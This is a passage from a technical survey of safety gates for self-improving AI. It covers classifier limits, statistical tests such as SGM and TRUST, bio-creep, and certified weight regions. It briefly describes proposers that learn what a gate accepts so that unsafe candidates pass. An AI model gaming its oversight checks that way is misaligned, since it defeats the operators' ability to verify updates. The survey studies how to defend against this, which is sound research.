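- The weights take only discrete values, as in quantised networks, which store each weight in a few bits.
- The system is so far from the safety boundary that every change the proposer can make is safe.
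- The run is short and the risk budget is generous.
- The designers restrict the proposer in advance, for example to a region they have already verified, and a classifier may then succeed inside it.

The first item covers any gate that reads the full weights, including the ball gate. The second also covers more cases than it appears to, because computers store all weights with finite precision. Scrivens suggests that overlap could survive rounding, but a deterministic oracle still gives each rounded set of weights a single verdict.

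Scrivens notes that a committee that accepts only by unanimous vote is itself a classifier. But the overlap assumption then has to hold for all the members' features taken together. In the two-weight example, suppose one member accepts when a is between −0.7 and 0.7, and another accepts when b is in the same range. Each member alone accepts about 31% of unsafe candidates. The committee accepts only candidates with a² + b² below 0.98, all of which are safe, and it accepts 68% of the safe candidates.

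Scrivens replies that learning during the run moves a gate along its tradeoff curve without changing the curve. This is true while the features stay the same. Adding an informative feature, or gathering more evidence about each candidate, improves the curve.

### How often the proposer produces unsafe candidates

The dual conditions also leave out base rates, and this second objection is again an analysis of the definitions. Let πₙ be the share of proposals at step n that are unsafe. The expected number of unsafe adoptions is then

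π₁δ₁ + π₂δ₂ + π₃δ₃ + …

Scrivens's risk sum is the special case in which every πₙ is 1. If the proposer improves, the true total can be far smaller.

The table compares a proposer that never improves with two that do. Each case uses the strict threshold from the first section, with δ = 0.01 and TPR = 0.092 at every step, and assumes that 81% of proposals are unsafe at the start, as in the robot example.

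| Unsafe share at step n | Unsafe adopted, 1,000 steps | Unsafe adopted, 1,000,000 steps | Safe adopted, 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 8.1 | 8,100 | 17,600 |
| 0.81/n | 0.061 | 0.12 | 92,400 |
| 0.81/n² | 0.013 | 0.013 | 92,400 |

In the last row, the expected number of unsafe adoptions is 0.013 even if the run never ends, so the chance of any is at most 1.3%. Safe adoptions continue at about 92 per 1,000 steps. This is an ordinary classifier with overlapping bell curves and a constant error rate. It still fails Scrivens's bounded-risk condition, because the δₙ add up to infinity. In the middle row, the expected number of unsafe adoptions grows without limit, but only logarithmically.

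This result is mostly due to the proposer. With an unsafe share of 0.81/n² at step n, accepting every proposal would lead to only about 1.3 unsafe adoptions in total. The gate makes that total 100 times smaller, but the total is finite because the proposer improves so quickly. An operator would find this improvement hard to confirm. By step 1,000, fewer than one proposal in a million is unsafe, and showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3.7 million labelled proposals, none of them unsafe.

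The assumption that δ is constant is also doubtful, because δₙ is an average over the unsafe candidates the proposer produces at that step. If the proposer learns what the gate accepts, its remaining unsafe candidates may be the ones most likely to pass. The review *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) reports that one saved verifier in a system called SEAR was wrong on 91% of the later task attempts it passed. This could reflect a higher δ, a higher share of bad attempts among all those it judged, or both.

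Scrivens's worst-case sum protects against a rise in the share of unsafe candidates, but not against a change in their characteristics. For a sound verifier, every term πₙδₙ is zero regardless of which candidates the proposer sends.

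## Can a gate that collects fresh evidence on each update avoid the limit?

A gate that collects fresh evidence on each update can avoid the limit if it collects more evidence as the run goes on. A classification gate classifies every candidate from the same features, so each stricter threshold makes it reject more safe candidates. A statistical gate can make up for a stricter threshold by measuring the candidate more times, and the number of measurements it needs grows only with the logarithm of the step number. The main difficulty is that most statistical gates test whether a candidate scores higher than the incumbent, and if the score can't exceed 100%, the system eventually runs out of improvements large enough to detect.

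### Freeze, reserve, test, adopt

The statistical gate outlined in the first section is the Statistical Gödel Machine (SGM) of Wu and colleagues. For each test k, SGM freezes the candidate, reserves an error level αₖ from a risk budget B, and tests the candidate against the incumbent on new tasks. It adopts the candidate only if the evidence passes the threshold for αₖ. If the test fails or is interrupted, SGM does not return αₖ to the budget.

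One suitable schedule is αₖ = B/(k(k + 1)). Since 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the first n levels add up to B(1 − 1/(n + 1)), which never exceeds B.

The guarantee follows from adding up the error probabilities, a step known as the union bound. Let Fₖ be the event that test k adopts a candidate that is no better than the incumbent. The test ensures that the probability of Fₖ is at most αₖ, whatever happened earlier in the run. Therefore

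P(F₁ or F₂ or F₃ or …) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … ≤ B

With B = 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that every adopted change is a real improvement, and therefore that the expected score never falls. The tests don't have to be independent, and the proposer may use all earlier results when it writes the next candidate. But the tasks in each test must be a fair sample drawn after the candidate is frozen, and the candidate must not be able to alter the program that scores it.

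### Testing by betting

A gate could save measurements by stopping as soon as the evidence is clear. With an ordinary test, checking repeatedly and stopping at the first pass raises the error rate, because every check is another chance to pass by luck. Anytime-valid tests allow any number of checks without this problem. They measure evidence with an e-value, which works like a gambler's capital.

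Suppose a gambler starts with 1 unit and bets half of the current capital on the candidate at every task. The capital is multiplied by 1.5 if only the candidate solves the task, is multiplied by 0.5 if only the incumbent does, and stays the same if they tie. When the candidate is no better than the incumbent, these bets are at best fair, so the expected capital never rises above 1.

Now suppose the gambler stops on reaching 40 units. If the candidate is no better, the expected capital can't exceed 1, and a chance above 1 in 40 of ever reaching 40 would push it past that. So the chance is at most 2.5%, however often the gate checks. This is a case of Ville's inequality. In general, the gate adopts a candidate once the capital reaches 1/αₖ, which is 40 for the first test when B = 0.05.

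A candidate can pass the first test with ten wins in a row, or with fifteen wins and three losses. If it wins three quarters of the tasks on which the two versions differ, the gate needs about 28 such tasks to pass it. The required capital rises to 20 trillion by the millionth test, but because capital compounds, the same candidate would need only about 230 such tasks.

The size of the bet affects which improvements the gate can detect. In some of Wu and colleagues' simulations, every observation was a win or a loss and the gate always bet 20% of its capital. At that bet size, capital tends to shrink if the candidate's true gain is below about 0.10, so the gate would usually miss gains this small even with unlimited data. Dividing the starting capital among several bet sizes is also valid and can allow the gate to detect smaller gains, although it can be less efficient when data are limited.

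### Why more evidence avoids the limit

The cost is easier to calculate for a test with a fixed number of observations, n, where each observation is the difference between the two versions' scores on one task. The gate adopts the candidate if the average difference is above √(2 ln(1/αₖ)/n). Wu and colleagues show that a candidate with a true gain of μ passes with probability at least 1 − m if

n > (2/μ²) · (√ln(1/αₖ) + √ln(1/m))²

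The table applies this formula with B = 0.05, a gain of 0.05 and a 90% chance of passing.

| Test | αₖ | Observations | Separation needed | Separation available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 9,500 | 3.2 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 25,200 | 6.6 | 7.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 39,800 | 8.7 | 10.0 |

The error level falls by a factor of 500 billion from the first test to the millionth, but the number of observations per test only about quadruples. Running all million tests would take about 38 billion observations.

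The last two columns connect this to the bell-curve formula for classifiers, TPR = Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) + Δ). To keep the true acceptance rate at 90% while the false acceptance rate falls, the separation Δ has to grow, which is impossible for a classifier with fixed features. At the error level of test 1,000, the best classifier with Δ = 1 would accept only about 8 safe candidates in a million. A statistical gate can increase Δ by collecting more observations, because its Δ is the gain times √n, divided by the standard deviation of the differences. The table assumes a standard deviation of 1, which is the worst case.

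The bound behind Scrivens's Theorem 1, TPR ≤ C · δ^β, also does not rule out a gate that avoids the limit by collecting more evidence on later updates. The theorem treats C as fixed, but C depends exponentially on the Rényi divergence, which is n times as large for n independent observations as for one. C therefore grows exponentially with n. If n grows in proportion to ln k, where k is the update number, C grows as a power of k and can cancel the fall in δ^β.

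The formula gives a sufficient number of observations, but a better test often needs fewer. Two versions of an agent usually get the same result on most tasks, which reduces the spread of the differences. If they differ on only 10% of tasks, a normal approximation suggests that the first test needs roughly 400 observations and the millionth about 3,000.

The limit returns if the gate can't keep increasing the evidence it collects per test. Wu and colleagues prove that if each test has at most N observations, each a win or a loss, the expected number of acceptances over an endless run is at most 2^N · B. For N = 512 this bound has 153 digits, too large to predict when a real run would stall, but the chance of passing drops much sooner. With that cap, a candidate with a gain of 0.10 passes the best possible test 62% of the time at test 1, 15% at test 10 and 4% at test 40.

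### How SGM performed in experiments

Wu and colleagues first tried SGM on choosing the settings of a numerical integration program, a small problem where they knew the true value of every change. They ran 2,000 trials of 40 rounds each. When the gate relied on a quick screen of eight tasks, 76.5% of the trials adopted at least one change that was not an improvement. With SGM, none did, and the final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%. SGM needed 8.9 times as many evaluations as the quick screen. But a simpler gate that tested each candidate at the 5% level, with no budget for the whole run, also made no errors and needed fewer evaluations than SGM.

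In simulations where many candidates had no effect, the whole-run budget reduced the share of trials with a false acceptance from between 3% and 4% to at most 0.2%. But almost all of the false acceptances it prevented were of changes that did neither good nor harm. The stronger guarantee also slowed progress in these short runs, because SGM missed more improvements than the simpler gate. When the larger improvements were worth 0.25, SGM accepted an average of 5.0 useful changes per trial, compared with 5.4 for the simpler gate. When they were worth 0.10, the averages were 0.3 and 1.3.

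Wu and colleagues also used SGM while training an image classifier. Each candidate came from further training at a different learning rate. In the first test, they compared the candidate with the incumbent on 25,000 images. Only the candidate was right on 3,941 of them and only the incumbent on 954, so the gate adopted the candidate. The next candidate had looked 0.4 percentage points better during development, but in the test only the candidate was right on 401 images and only the incumbent on 405, so the gate rejected the candidate. Two tests are too few to show how often the gate makes mistakes. The images also came from a fixed pool, so the guarantee covers accuracy on that pool and not on new images.

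### A bounded score runs out of gains

A score that must lie between 0 and 1 can rise by 0.05 at most 20 times. A gate might indefinitely keep a true acceptance rate of 90% for candidates with a gain of 0.05, but it would soon have no such candidates left to accept.

An endless series of improvements therefore needs gains that shrink towards zero, and the required number of observations grows as 1/gain². Suppose the j-th gain is 1/(j(j + 1)), so that the gains are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and add up to 1. If every candidate is an improvement, the formula above gives about 95 observations for the first test, 450,000 for the tenth and 5.1 billion for the hundredth. Almost all of this increase comes from the small gains rather than the strict error levels.

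An operator can avoid this problem by testing candidates against a fixed safety threshold, such as a minimum score of 0.90. Accepting a candidate that scores 0.95 uses up none of the margin, so the next one can also score 0.95. The gate needs about 2,400 observations for such a candidate at test 1, 6,300 at test 1,000 and 9,900 at test 1,000,000. These are a quarter of the earlier figures because a single score has half the range of a difference between two scores.

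Such a gate can satisfy both of Scrivens's dual conditions. Its false acceptance rates add up to at most B. If some fixed share of safe candidates clears the threshold by 0.05, the gate accepts at least 90% of those candidates at every step, so its true acceptance rates add up to infinity. The gate doesn't ensure that the system improves, since a candidate scoring 0.95 could replace one scoring 0.99. The operator would need a second rule for usefulness, but mistakes in that rule wouldn't affect the safety guarantee.

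Testing against a fixed standard is an established idea. In 2015, Philip Thomas and colleagues introduced high-confidence policy improvement, which tests policies, the rules a system uses to choose its actions. According to Wu and colleagues, the method uses records of how earlier policies performed to check whether a new policy's expected reward is above a level set by the user. It includes a version for repeated updates, but the operator of a long run would still need to set a total error budget.

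Testing against a fixed threshold takes many tasks when failures are rare. If the specification allows at most one serious failure per million tasks, even a candidate that never fails would need about 3.7 million tasks to pass test 1 and about 17 million to pass test 1,000. Proofs are most attractive for requirements like this, because a valid proof can rule out a failure without waiting to observe it.

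### Two different rules called "Two-Gate"

Two groups have proposed different "Two-Gate" rules for self-improving systems. Cai and colleagues' rule protects what an agent can already do. The rule in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) limits how complex the system can become.

Cai and colleagues' rule measures a candidate's gain on tasks the incumbent fails and its average change, up or down, on tasks the incumbent solves. The gain must outweigh the largest change the rule allows on solved tasks, plus an allowance for measurement error. If the error probabilities for all steps stay within a total budget, the guaranteed gains add up over the run.

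This creates a performance ceiling below 100%. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of tasks, the rule allows an average change of 10 percentage points on solved tasks, and the error allowance is 2 points. No candidate can gain more than 10 points overall, but the rule deducts 9 points for possible losses (90% of 10) and 2 for error. This 11-point deduction exceeds any possible gain, so the rule rejects every candidate, even one that would cause no losses.

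Cai and colleagues propose an alternative rule that deducts measured losses plus an error allowance, and can accept improvements above that ceiling. It still needs more evidence as the score approaches 100%. They prove that in the worst case, the number of evaluations must grow at least in proportion to 1/gap, where the gap is the distance to a perfect score. Their design requires both the number of tasks and the number of runs per task to grow roughly as 1/gap².

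They also show that a lack of evidence can be mistaken for a lack of progress. An agent generated 288 modifications to its own harness for solving data-science problems. When the researchers re-evaluated them on separate tasks, between 26% and 39% appeared to meet the improvement target, depending on how the agent had generated them. The original validation, with 48 tasks in each setting, had approved only two. One rejected modification had an estimated gain of 14.6 points on failed tasks, but its lower confidence bound was 3.8 and the rule required at least 5. Further runs supported a gain of at least 5.5 points.

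Wang and colleagues address a different problem, the need for new data in every test. Their rule lets a system reuse one validation set for any number of edits, as long as every version it could adopt belongs to a family of predictors fixed before anyone looks at the validation data. The family must also have a limited VC dimension, the measure of flexibility described earlier.

With high probability, the validation error of every predictor in the family is within e of its true error. The rule accepts an edit only if the validation error falls by at least 2e + τ, where τ is a margin chosen in advance. Measurement error can account for at most 2e of that fall, so the true error falls by at least τ. The bound on measurement error holds for all the predictors at once, so the gate doesn't have to divide its allowed probability of failure among the edits.

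Ignoring constants, e is about √(K/n) for a family of VC dimension K and n validation examples. With K = 1,000 and n = 1,000,000, e is about 0.03, so an edit has to reduce the validation error by more than 0.06. Large neural networks can have a VC dimension in the millions or more, which would make this bound useless unless the cap restricted them severely.

Wang and colleagues prove that if the system can increase its own capacity without limit, no amount of data is enough to guarantee learning for every possible distribution of examples. A cap on capacity prevents this, but the number of gains is still finite. For example, if the initial error is 0.30, the best error in the family is 0.05 and τ is 0.01, the rule can accept at most 25 edits.

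### Limiting the share of bad acceptances

SGM is designed to prevent even one bad acceptance, which makes it slow. TRUST, the gate that Gao and colleagues published in November 2026, limits the expected share of accepted updates that are bad. An update counts as bad only if it reduces the expected score by at least a stated tolerance. In the main experiments, the limit on the share was 30% and the tolerance was 10 percentage points.

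The gate can relax its tests as it accepts more updates, because one bad update among five adds less to the share of accepted updates that are bad than one bad update on its own. Suppose the gate assigns 0.01 from its budget to a test. The test's error level is 0.01 if the gate has accepted no updates yet, and 0.05 if it has accepted four. In the second case, a bad update would be at most one fifth of all acceptances, so its expected contribution to the share is at most 0.05/5, or 0.01. The expected contributions of all tests therefore add up to no more than the budget. A language model sets how much of the budget each candidate gets, but the guarantee holds even if the allocation is poor.

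TRUST also reuses its test data. In the experiments, it drew 40 tasks from a pool of 200 in each of 30 rounds, and after ten rounds it had used about 89% of the pool. The proposer received feedback from earlier rounds, so it could produce candidates that did better on those tasks but not on others.

TRUST requires stronger evidence from reused tasks. The tolerance boundary is a loss of 10 points, and the guarantee assumes that a bad candidate still loses at least 8 points on average on those tasks. Gao and colleagues chose this 2-point correction and say they have no method for finding the right value from data. In one setting, the measured share of inferior acceptances was 23% with no correction, 10% with the standard one and zero with one three times as large. After the first few rounds, the guarantee depends heavily on this unverified assumption.

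Across three benchmarks and two language models, the average share of inferior acceptances was 45.59% with the greedy gate and 2.78% with TRUST. TRUST's share was far below its guaranteed limit, even though the measure counted every accepted update that failed to improve the score on separate test tasks, including small losses and ties. The largest fall in score during a run averaged 5.0 points with the greedy gate and 0.05 points with TRUST.

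The effect on final performance was much smaller. TRUST gained an average of 24.8 points and the greedy gate 23.6, and the greedy gate finished ahead in two of the six settings. The greedy gate accepted many bad updates, but it also accepted 38% to 60% of the real improvements, compared with 11% to 21% for TRUST. Gao and colleagues had built known weaknesses into the starting agent, so large improvements were available early. A system without such obvious faults would probably offer fewer gains large enough for a statistical gate to detect with 40 tasks.

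In the same experiments, one version of SGM accepted no updates and another accepted three across all its runs, although Gao and colleagues gave both a total error budget of 50%. This is mostly because the samples were small. With 40 tasks, the fixed-sample rule requires an average improvement of about 32 points in the first round and 52 points in the thirtieth. The comparison shows that SGM is impractical with so little data, but not how the two methods would compare with thousands of tasks per round.

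### When an edit changes the tasks

All these tests assume that a candidate will face the same kinds of tasks after adoption as it did during testing. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) considers agents for which this may be false because they help generate their own data and evaluations. Its proposed system, SEA, freezes the underlying language model and uses an anytime-valid gate with a fixed total error budget to decide which edits to the harness to accept.

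SEA's gate runs the candidate and the incumbent on the same tasks and calculates a lower confidence bound on the candidate's gain. It then subtracts a penalty for the change in conditions that the edit might cause. The penalty is larger when the two versions' reward distributions are very different. The gate accepts the edit if the result is above a small negative tolerance. Otherwise it keeps the incumbent, indefinitely if necessary.

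The error levels fall roughly as 1/(k ln² k), the slow schedule that allows a classifier to meet both dual conditions. The choice of schedule matters much less for a gate that collects more evidence over time. By the sample-size formula above, SEA's schedule would reduce the millionth test from 39,800 observations to about 32,000.

Sengupta takes the statistical components from published work but does not prove that their combination is safe. The penalty's size depends on how strongly an edit affects the agent's future tasks, and the operator would need a reliable upper limit on this effect. There is no evidence yet of how well the gate works on realistic tasks. Sengupta tested SEA on 52 software-repair problems but left this gate out because it took too long to run. Other parts of the system helped one model solve four more problems and another solve five more.

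### Bio-creep

Medical statisticians met many of these problems earlier. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed letting companies update approved machine-learning software under a plan agreed in advance, without a new review each time. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studied what could go wrong if updates were approved automatically under such a plan. Its main concern was "bio-creep", a term from drug trials for a gradual decline through a series of products that each seem almost as good as the last.

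One of their simulations shows how this happens. The software was scored on sensitivity, the share of sick patients it detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. Each update lowered one score by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which score fell. The policy approved an update if one score improved and neither fell by more than 5 points relative to the current version. Every update met this standard, but each pair of updates lowered both scores by 1.25 points. Twenty such updates would lower both by 12.5 points without any statistical error by the policy.

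Feng and colleagues prevented performance from declining over successive updates by comparing each update with every previously approved version. If two updates leave the software worse than the original on both scores, the second fails the comparison. The stricter policies controlled the decline but approved some good updates more slowly. In a simulation where the proposed models alternately improved and got worse, the policy that checked only the latest version had the highest average performance.

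An error budget can run out, which statisticians call "alpha-death". If a policy must limit bad approvals over an unlimited period, it keeps using up its budget without regaining any, so later updates are less and less likely to be approved. A gate can compensate by collecting more data, but a medical company may not have enough patients.

One of Feng and colleagues' policies limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of about 15 updates. This keeps later tests powerful, but the expected total could reach about two over 150 updates. Another policy restores some of its allowance for error whenever a new version proves better than the last benchmark.

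These guarantees of error control also hold only if the data come from the same distribution throughout, as the follow-up paper *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out. A hospital's patients can change over several years, and an agent's tasks may change much faster.

TRUST's tolerance also allows gradual decline. It compares each candidate only with the incumbent and doesn't count a loss of less than 10 points as bad. Ten accepted updates that each lost 9 points would lower the score by 90 points, while the measured share of bad acceptances stayed at zero. Gao and colleagues' bound on the total loss allows for this by including up to 10 points for every acceptance. In their experiments, the largest average fall in any setting was 0.27 points, but those runs lasted only 30 rounds.

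Setting the tolerance to zero would prevent TRUST from accepting small improvements with little data. A candidate that gains 1 point is 11 points above the cutoff if a 10-point loss is tolerated, but only 1 point above it if no loss is. The number of observations needed is inversely proportional to the square of this distance, so removing the tolerance would require about 121 times as many. Feng and colleagues' remedy would keep the tolerance but also apply it to comparisons with every earlier version. Barring test errors, the score could then never fall more than 10 points below its previous best.

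## How can a change to a network's weights be proved safe?

A verifier can prove a change safe by proving that every setting of the weights in some region is safe, then checking that the new weights lie inside that region. The check takes almost no time, even if the proof is slow. The two main kinds of certified region are a Lipschitz ball, which limits the total distance the weights may move, and a locally invariant domain, which gives each weight its own permitted range.

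Both methods can certify useful changes to small networks, and the second has also worked on the last layer of larger ones. Nobody seems to have published a useful certified region for all the weights of a large language model, because the provably safe region shrinks quickly as networks get deeper.

### The Lipschitz ball

The robot gate in the first section is a Lipschitz ball. It accepts a candidate whose weights are less than r = m/L away from those of a verified controller, where m is that controller's safety margin and L is the Lipschitz constant. Scrivens proves soundness with the triangle inequality. The verified controller keeps the robot at least m away from every obstacle throughout each route. An accepted candidate always puts the robot less than L · r = m away from where the verified controller would put it at the same moment, so the robot never reaches an obstacle.

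Scrivens tried 5,000 random controllers and kept the one with the largest margin, 0.326. Dividing that margin by L = 44.57 gives the radius of 0.0073. A candidate at distance 0.005 can shift the path by at most 0.223, so the robot still clears every obstacle by at least 0.103.

The gate measures distance from the verified controller, not the current one, so a long series of small accepted changes can't add up to an unsafe one. But the system also can't move further than r from that controller until someone verifies a new one.

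### How large a step fits inside the ball

Suppose the proposer adds an independent random number to each of d weights, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The squared length of the whole change, divided by σ², then follows a chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom. The share of proposals inside the ball is

P(χ²_d < r²/σ²)

Scrivens uses this as the true acceptance rate, although strictly it is the share of all proposals, safe and unsafe.

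A chi-square variable has mean d and standard deviation √(2d). When d is large, nearly every random change therefore has a length close to σ√d, and the gate accepts most of them only if σ is below about r/√d. For the robot, that is 0.0073/15.5, or 0.00047. The formula shows how sharp the cutoff is:

| σ, the typical change to one weight | Typical length of the whole change | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|
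| 0.00033 | 0.0051 | nearly 100% |
| 0.00045 | 0.0070 | 86% |
| 0.0005 | 0.0077 | 11% |
| 0.0006 | 0.0093 | under one in a million |

In the 500-step test of this gate, Scrivens used σ = 0.00033, and the gate accepted every candidate. The original random changes had σ = 0.01, about 30 times larger.

If the permitted distance r stayed the same, a network with 100 times as many weights would have to change each weight by one tenth as much. A proposer that follows a gradient can improve more within the same distance by moving in a single useful direction. In one such test, the system moved 95% of the permitted distance and improved its score by about 3%.

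Limiting which weights may change can also increase the permitted distance. The robot's network has 12 time constants, which set how quickly its neurons respond. When only these could change, the permitted distance was 37 times as large as when the whole network could change.

### Proved and estimated constants

The proof is only as reliable as the value of L. Scrivens repeated the construction for seven sizes of network, using one constant estimated by sampling and another derived mathematically. These controllers, including the one with 240 weights, differ from the one above. The last two columns of the table show each radius divided by √d.

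| Weights | Estimated radius | Derived radius | Step size from estimate | Step size from derivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 0.063 | 0.0090 | 0.0069 | 0.00098 |
| 240 | 0.026 | 0.0021 | 0.0017 | 0.00013 |
| 2,688 | 0.035 | 0.00017 | 0.00067 | 0.0000033 |
| 17,408 | 0.024 | 0.00003 | 0.00018 | 0.00000024 |

The derived radius is about 13 times smaller than the estimated one at 240 weights, and about 770 times smaller at 17,408. Scrivens says the gate has an unconditional false acceptance rate of zero up to 17,408 weights, but the step sizes the study quotes as usable come from the estimated radius. Those step sizes shrink roughly as 1/√d, where d is the number of weights, while step sizes based on the derived radius shrink roughly as 1/d^1.5. The faster shrinkage may be specific to the study's recurrent network. For ordinary feedforward controllers with 130 to 4,610 weights, the derived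 constant was 45.7 at every size.

Part of the gap probably comes from a loose derivation, but sampling can also make the estimate too low. Suppose the robot's path depends on only one direction in the space of weights. A random change to all 17,408 weights would point almost entirely in other directions. After 200 random changes, the largest effect found would typically be about 2% of the true constant. Even multiplied by 2.5, as Scrivens does for safety, the estimate would be about 18 times too small. With 240 weights, the same procedure would give about half the true value.

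This is an extreme case, but it shows why random tests can mislead. Random candidates from inside the ball miss the dangerous direction for the same reason, so 200 safe results out of 200 provide little evidence about that direction. A proposer that follows a gradient could find it much more easily. In one later experiment with estimated constants, one of five runs accepted six unsafe candidates, so the margin or the constant must have been invalid in that run.

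The soundness proof needs a constant that holds throughout the ball, but the derived constant gives the sensitivity only at the centre, and sensitivity can rise as the weights move away from there. Scrivens calls the constant a "trajectory-specific" bound and obtains it from a forward sensitivity equation, which calculates how the path of one controller would respond to a tiny change in each weight.

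A network with two weights shows the difference. It multiplies its input by w₁, replaces any negative result with zero, and multiplies by w₂. With an input of 1 and both weights equal to 1, the output is 1. If the specification requires an output below 1.5, the margin is 0.5.

At the centre, the output changes by at most √2, or about 1.41, per unit of distance. Using this as L gives a radius of 0.5/√2, or 0.354. The gate would then accept raising both weights by 0.24, a change of length 0.339, even though the resulting output of 1.24 × 1.24 = 1.54 is unsafe. Within a ball of radius r, the rate of change can be as high as √2 + r, and allowing for this reduces the valid radius to 0.293.

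Scrivens's appendix contains no step that extends the bound beyond the centre of the ball, so the claim of unconditional safety is not fully proved as written. The bound could well hold throughout the ball, because the sensitivity may hardly change in a ball as small as 0.0021 and the derived constant is already 13 times the estimate.

Scrivens also gives a cruder bound, based on Grönwall's inequality, that depends only on the sizes of the weight matrices and the length of the run. The matrix sizes change by at most r inside the ball, so the bound is easy to extend from the centre to the whole ball. It gives L = 3,227 for a controller with 240 weights, which would reduce the permitted distance from 0.0073 to about 0.0001. As printed, the bound limits changes in the controller's commands but not in the robot's path, so a full proof would also have to account for the robot's physics.

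### The ball for a transformer

Most language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. Engineers often fine-tune them with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Scrivens derives a Lipschitz constant for the added matrices in each layer k:

L_k ≤ (‖γ_k‖/√ε) · (‖W_v‖/√d_k) · √(2p)

Here γ_k are the scaling factors in the layer's normalisation step, and ε is a small stabilising constant in the same step. W_v is the largest of the frozen matrices that carry information between words, d_k is the width of an attention head, and p is the number of matrices that LoRA adapts in each layer. The gate multiplies each layer's constant by the distance its added weights have moved, and accepts the change if the sum over all layers is at most m.

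| Network | Layers | Constant per layer | Permitted distance per layer | Training steps that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy | 2 | 259.7 | 0.00058 | 11.6 |
| Small | 6 | 165.2 | 0.00030 | 6.1 |
| GPT-2 | 12 | 142.5 | 0.00018 | 3.5 |
| Qwen-7B | 28 | 94.0 | 0.00011 | 2.3 |

Even these few steps are probably too many. A change in an early layer passes through every later layer, each of which may amplify it. Scrivens's derivation therefore multiplies each L_k by the constants of all the later layers. The distances in the table appear to omit this multiplication, since they match a margin of 0.3 divided by the number of layers and by L_k alone. If each later layer doubled the change, the first of Qwen-7B's 28 layers would be allowed only about one sixty-millionth of a training step. The final formula for L_k also omits, without explanation, several factors that appear earlier in the derivation,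 including the size of the layer's input.

The upper bound on amplification can be enormous. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with 145 million weights while limiting how much a change in input could change the output. With a bound below 10, a model reached 21% accuracy on internet text, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. Matching the ordinary model required a bound of 10²⁶⁴.

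These numbers describe sensitivity to changes in inputs, but Newhouse and colleagues explain that sensitivity to changes in early layers' weights depends on how strongly later layers respond to their inputs. The real sensitivity is probably far below the bound. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest value inside the model with the bound of 10²⁶⁴ was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. The bounds are so large because the exact constant is hard to compute, so researchers usually multiply or add the bounds for individual components.

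*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that a finite constant exists when the weights stay within a bounded set, again as a product over the components. The problem is finding one small enough to permit real training. Scrivens's tests on language models relied on estimated constants.

### The largest safe box

A ball limits changes to every weight equally, although a network may tolerate large changes to some weights and hardly any to others. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) instead look for the largest locally invariant domain, a connected region of weight settings that contains the current weights and in which every setting meets the specification. The specification is typically a minimum accuracy on an earlier task.

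Finding the largest region of any shape in which every setting of the weights keeps a network safe is intractable, so the regions used are mainly boxes, in which each weight has its own lower and upper limit. Even checking a box exactly is very hard. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, studied how hard it is to decide whether every setting of the weights in a box is safe. For networks with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, the problem is complete for the complexity class ∀ℝ, which makes it roughly as hard as proving that a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has no solution in real numbers.

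Neural network verification usually varies the inputs and keeps the weights fixed, which appears to be easier. Each layer then multiplies unknown values by known weights. When the weights are also unknown, later layers multiply unknowns together, as in the product w₁w₂ above. Wurm shows that narrow boxes can be just as hard in the worst case.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues avoid this difficulty with interval bound propagation, which calculates a range that is sure to contain every possible output but may be too wide. The two-weight network shows how it works. Let both weights vary between 0.8 and 1.2, with an input of 1:

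1. The first multiplication gives a value between 0.8 and 1.2.
2. ReLU leaves this range unchanged, because it contains no negative values.
3. The second multiplication gives an output between 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44.

The upper limit is below 1.5, so the whole box is safe. If each weight could move by 0.25, the upper limit would be 1.56 and the proof would fail, even though most points in that box are safe.

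For whole matrices, a faster formula uses the centre and half-width of each interval. In this example it gives 1 ± (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.04), or 0.56 to 1.44. The lower limit is lower than necessary, but the range still contains every possible output. The calculation takes at most four times as much computation as running the network normally.

An optimiser then searches for the largest box that passes. In the example, with half-widths a₁ and a₂, it maximises the box's area subject to (1 + a₁)(1 + a₂) < 1.5. A wider range for one weight means a narrower one for the other, and the best solution gives both a half-width of about 0.22.

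Real networks have too many weights to solve this directly, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use a primal-dual method. It maximises

size of box + λ × (permitted error − worst-case error)

where λ acts as a price for breaking the specification. The method alternates between adjusting the box and adjusting λ. When the worst-case error exceeds the limit, λ rises until shrinking the box becomes worthwhile. Accuracy changes in jumps, so the optimiser uses a smooth substitute based on the probability the network gives to the correct answer. The final certificate uses the worst-case accuracy itself.

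The largest box isn't always the most useful. In one test, the optimiser kept enlarging the box for 1,000 rounds, but the boxes that left the most room for learning the next task appeared early. The optimiser seemed to add volume by widening the ranges of weights that hardly affected the output. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore save boxes during optimisation and choose among them later.

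Once a box is certified, an operator can use any training method and any data. If an update moves a weight outside its range, the system resets it to the nearest permitted value. For example, if an update sets w₁ = 1.5 and w₂ = 0.9, the system changes w₁ to 1.22 and leaves w₂ alone, which gives an output of 1.10. This repairs a candidate that a simple gate would reject, although the repaired version may be less useful. To preserve several tasks, the system must keep its weights in the overlap of all their boxes.

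### Certificates for image classifiers

Training inside boxes came from InterContiNet, a method for learning a series of tasks without forgetting earlier ones (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022, *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*). The method starts with a large box and shrinks it until the worst-case accuracy on the current task is high enough. The box for each new task must lie inside the previous one.

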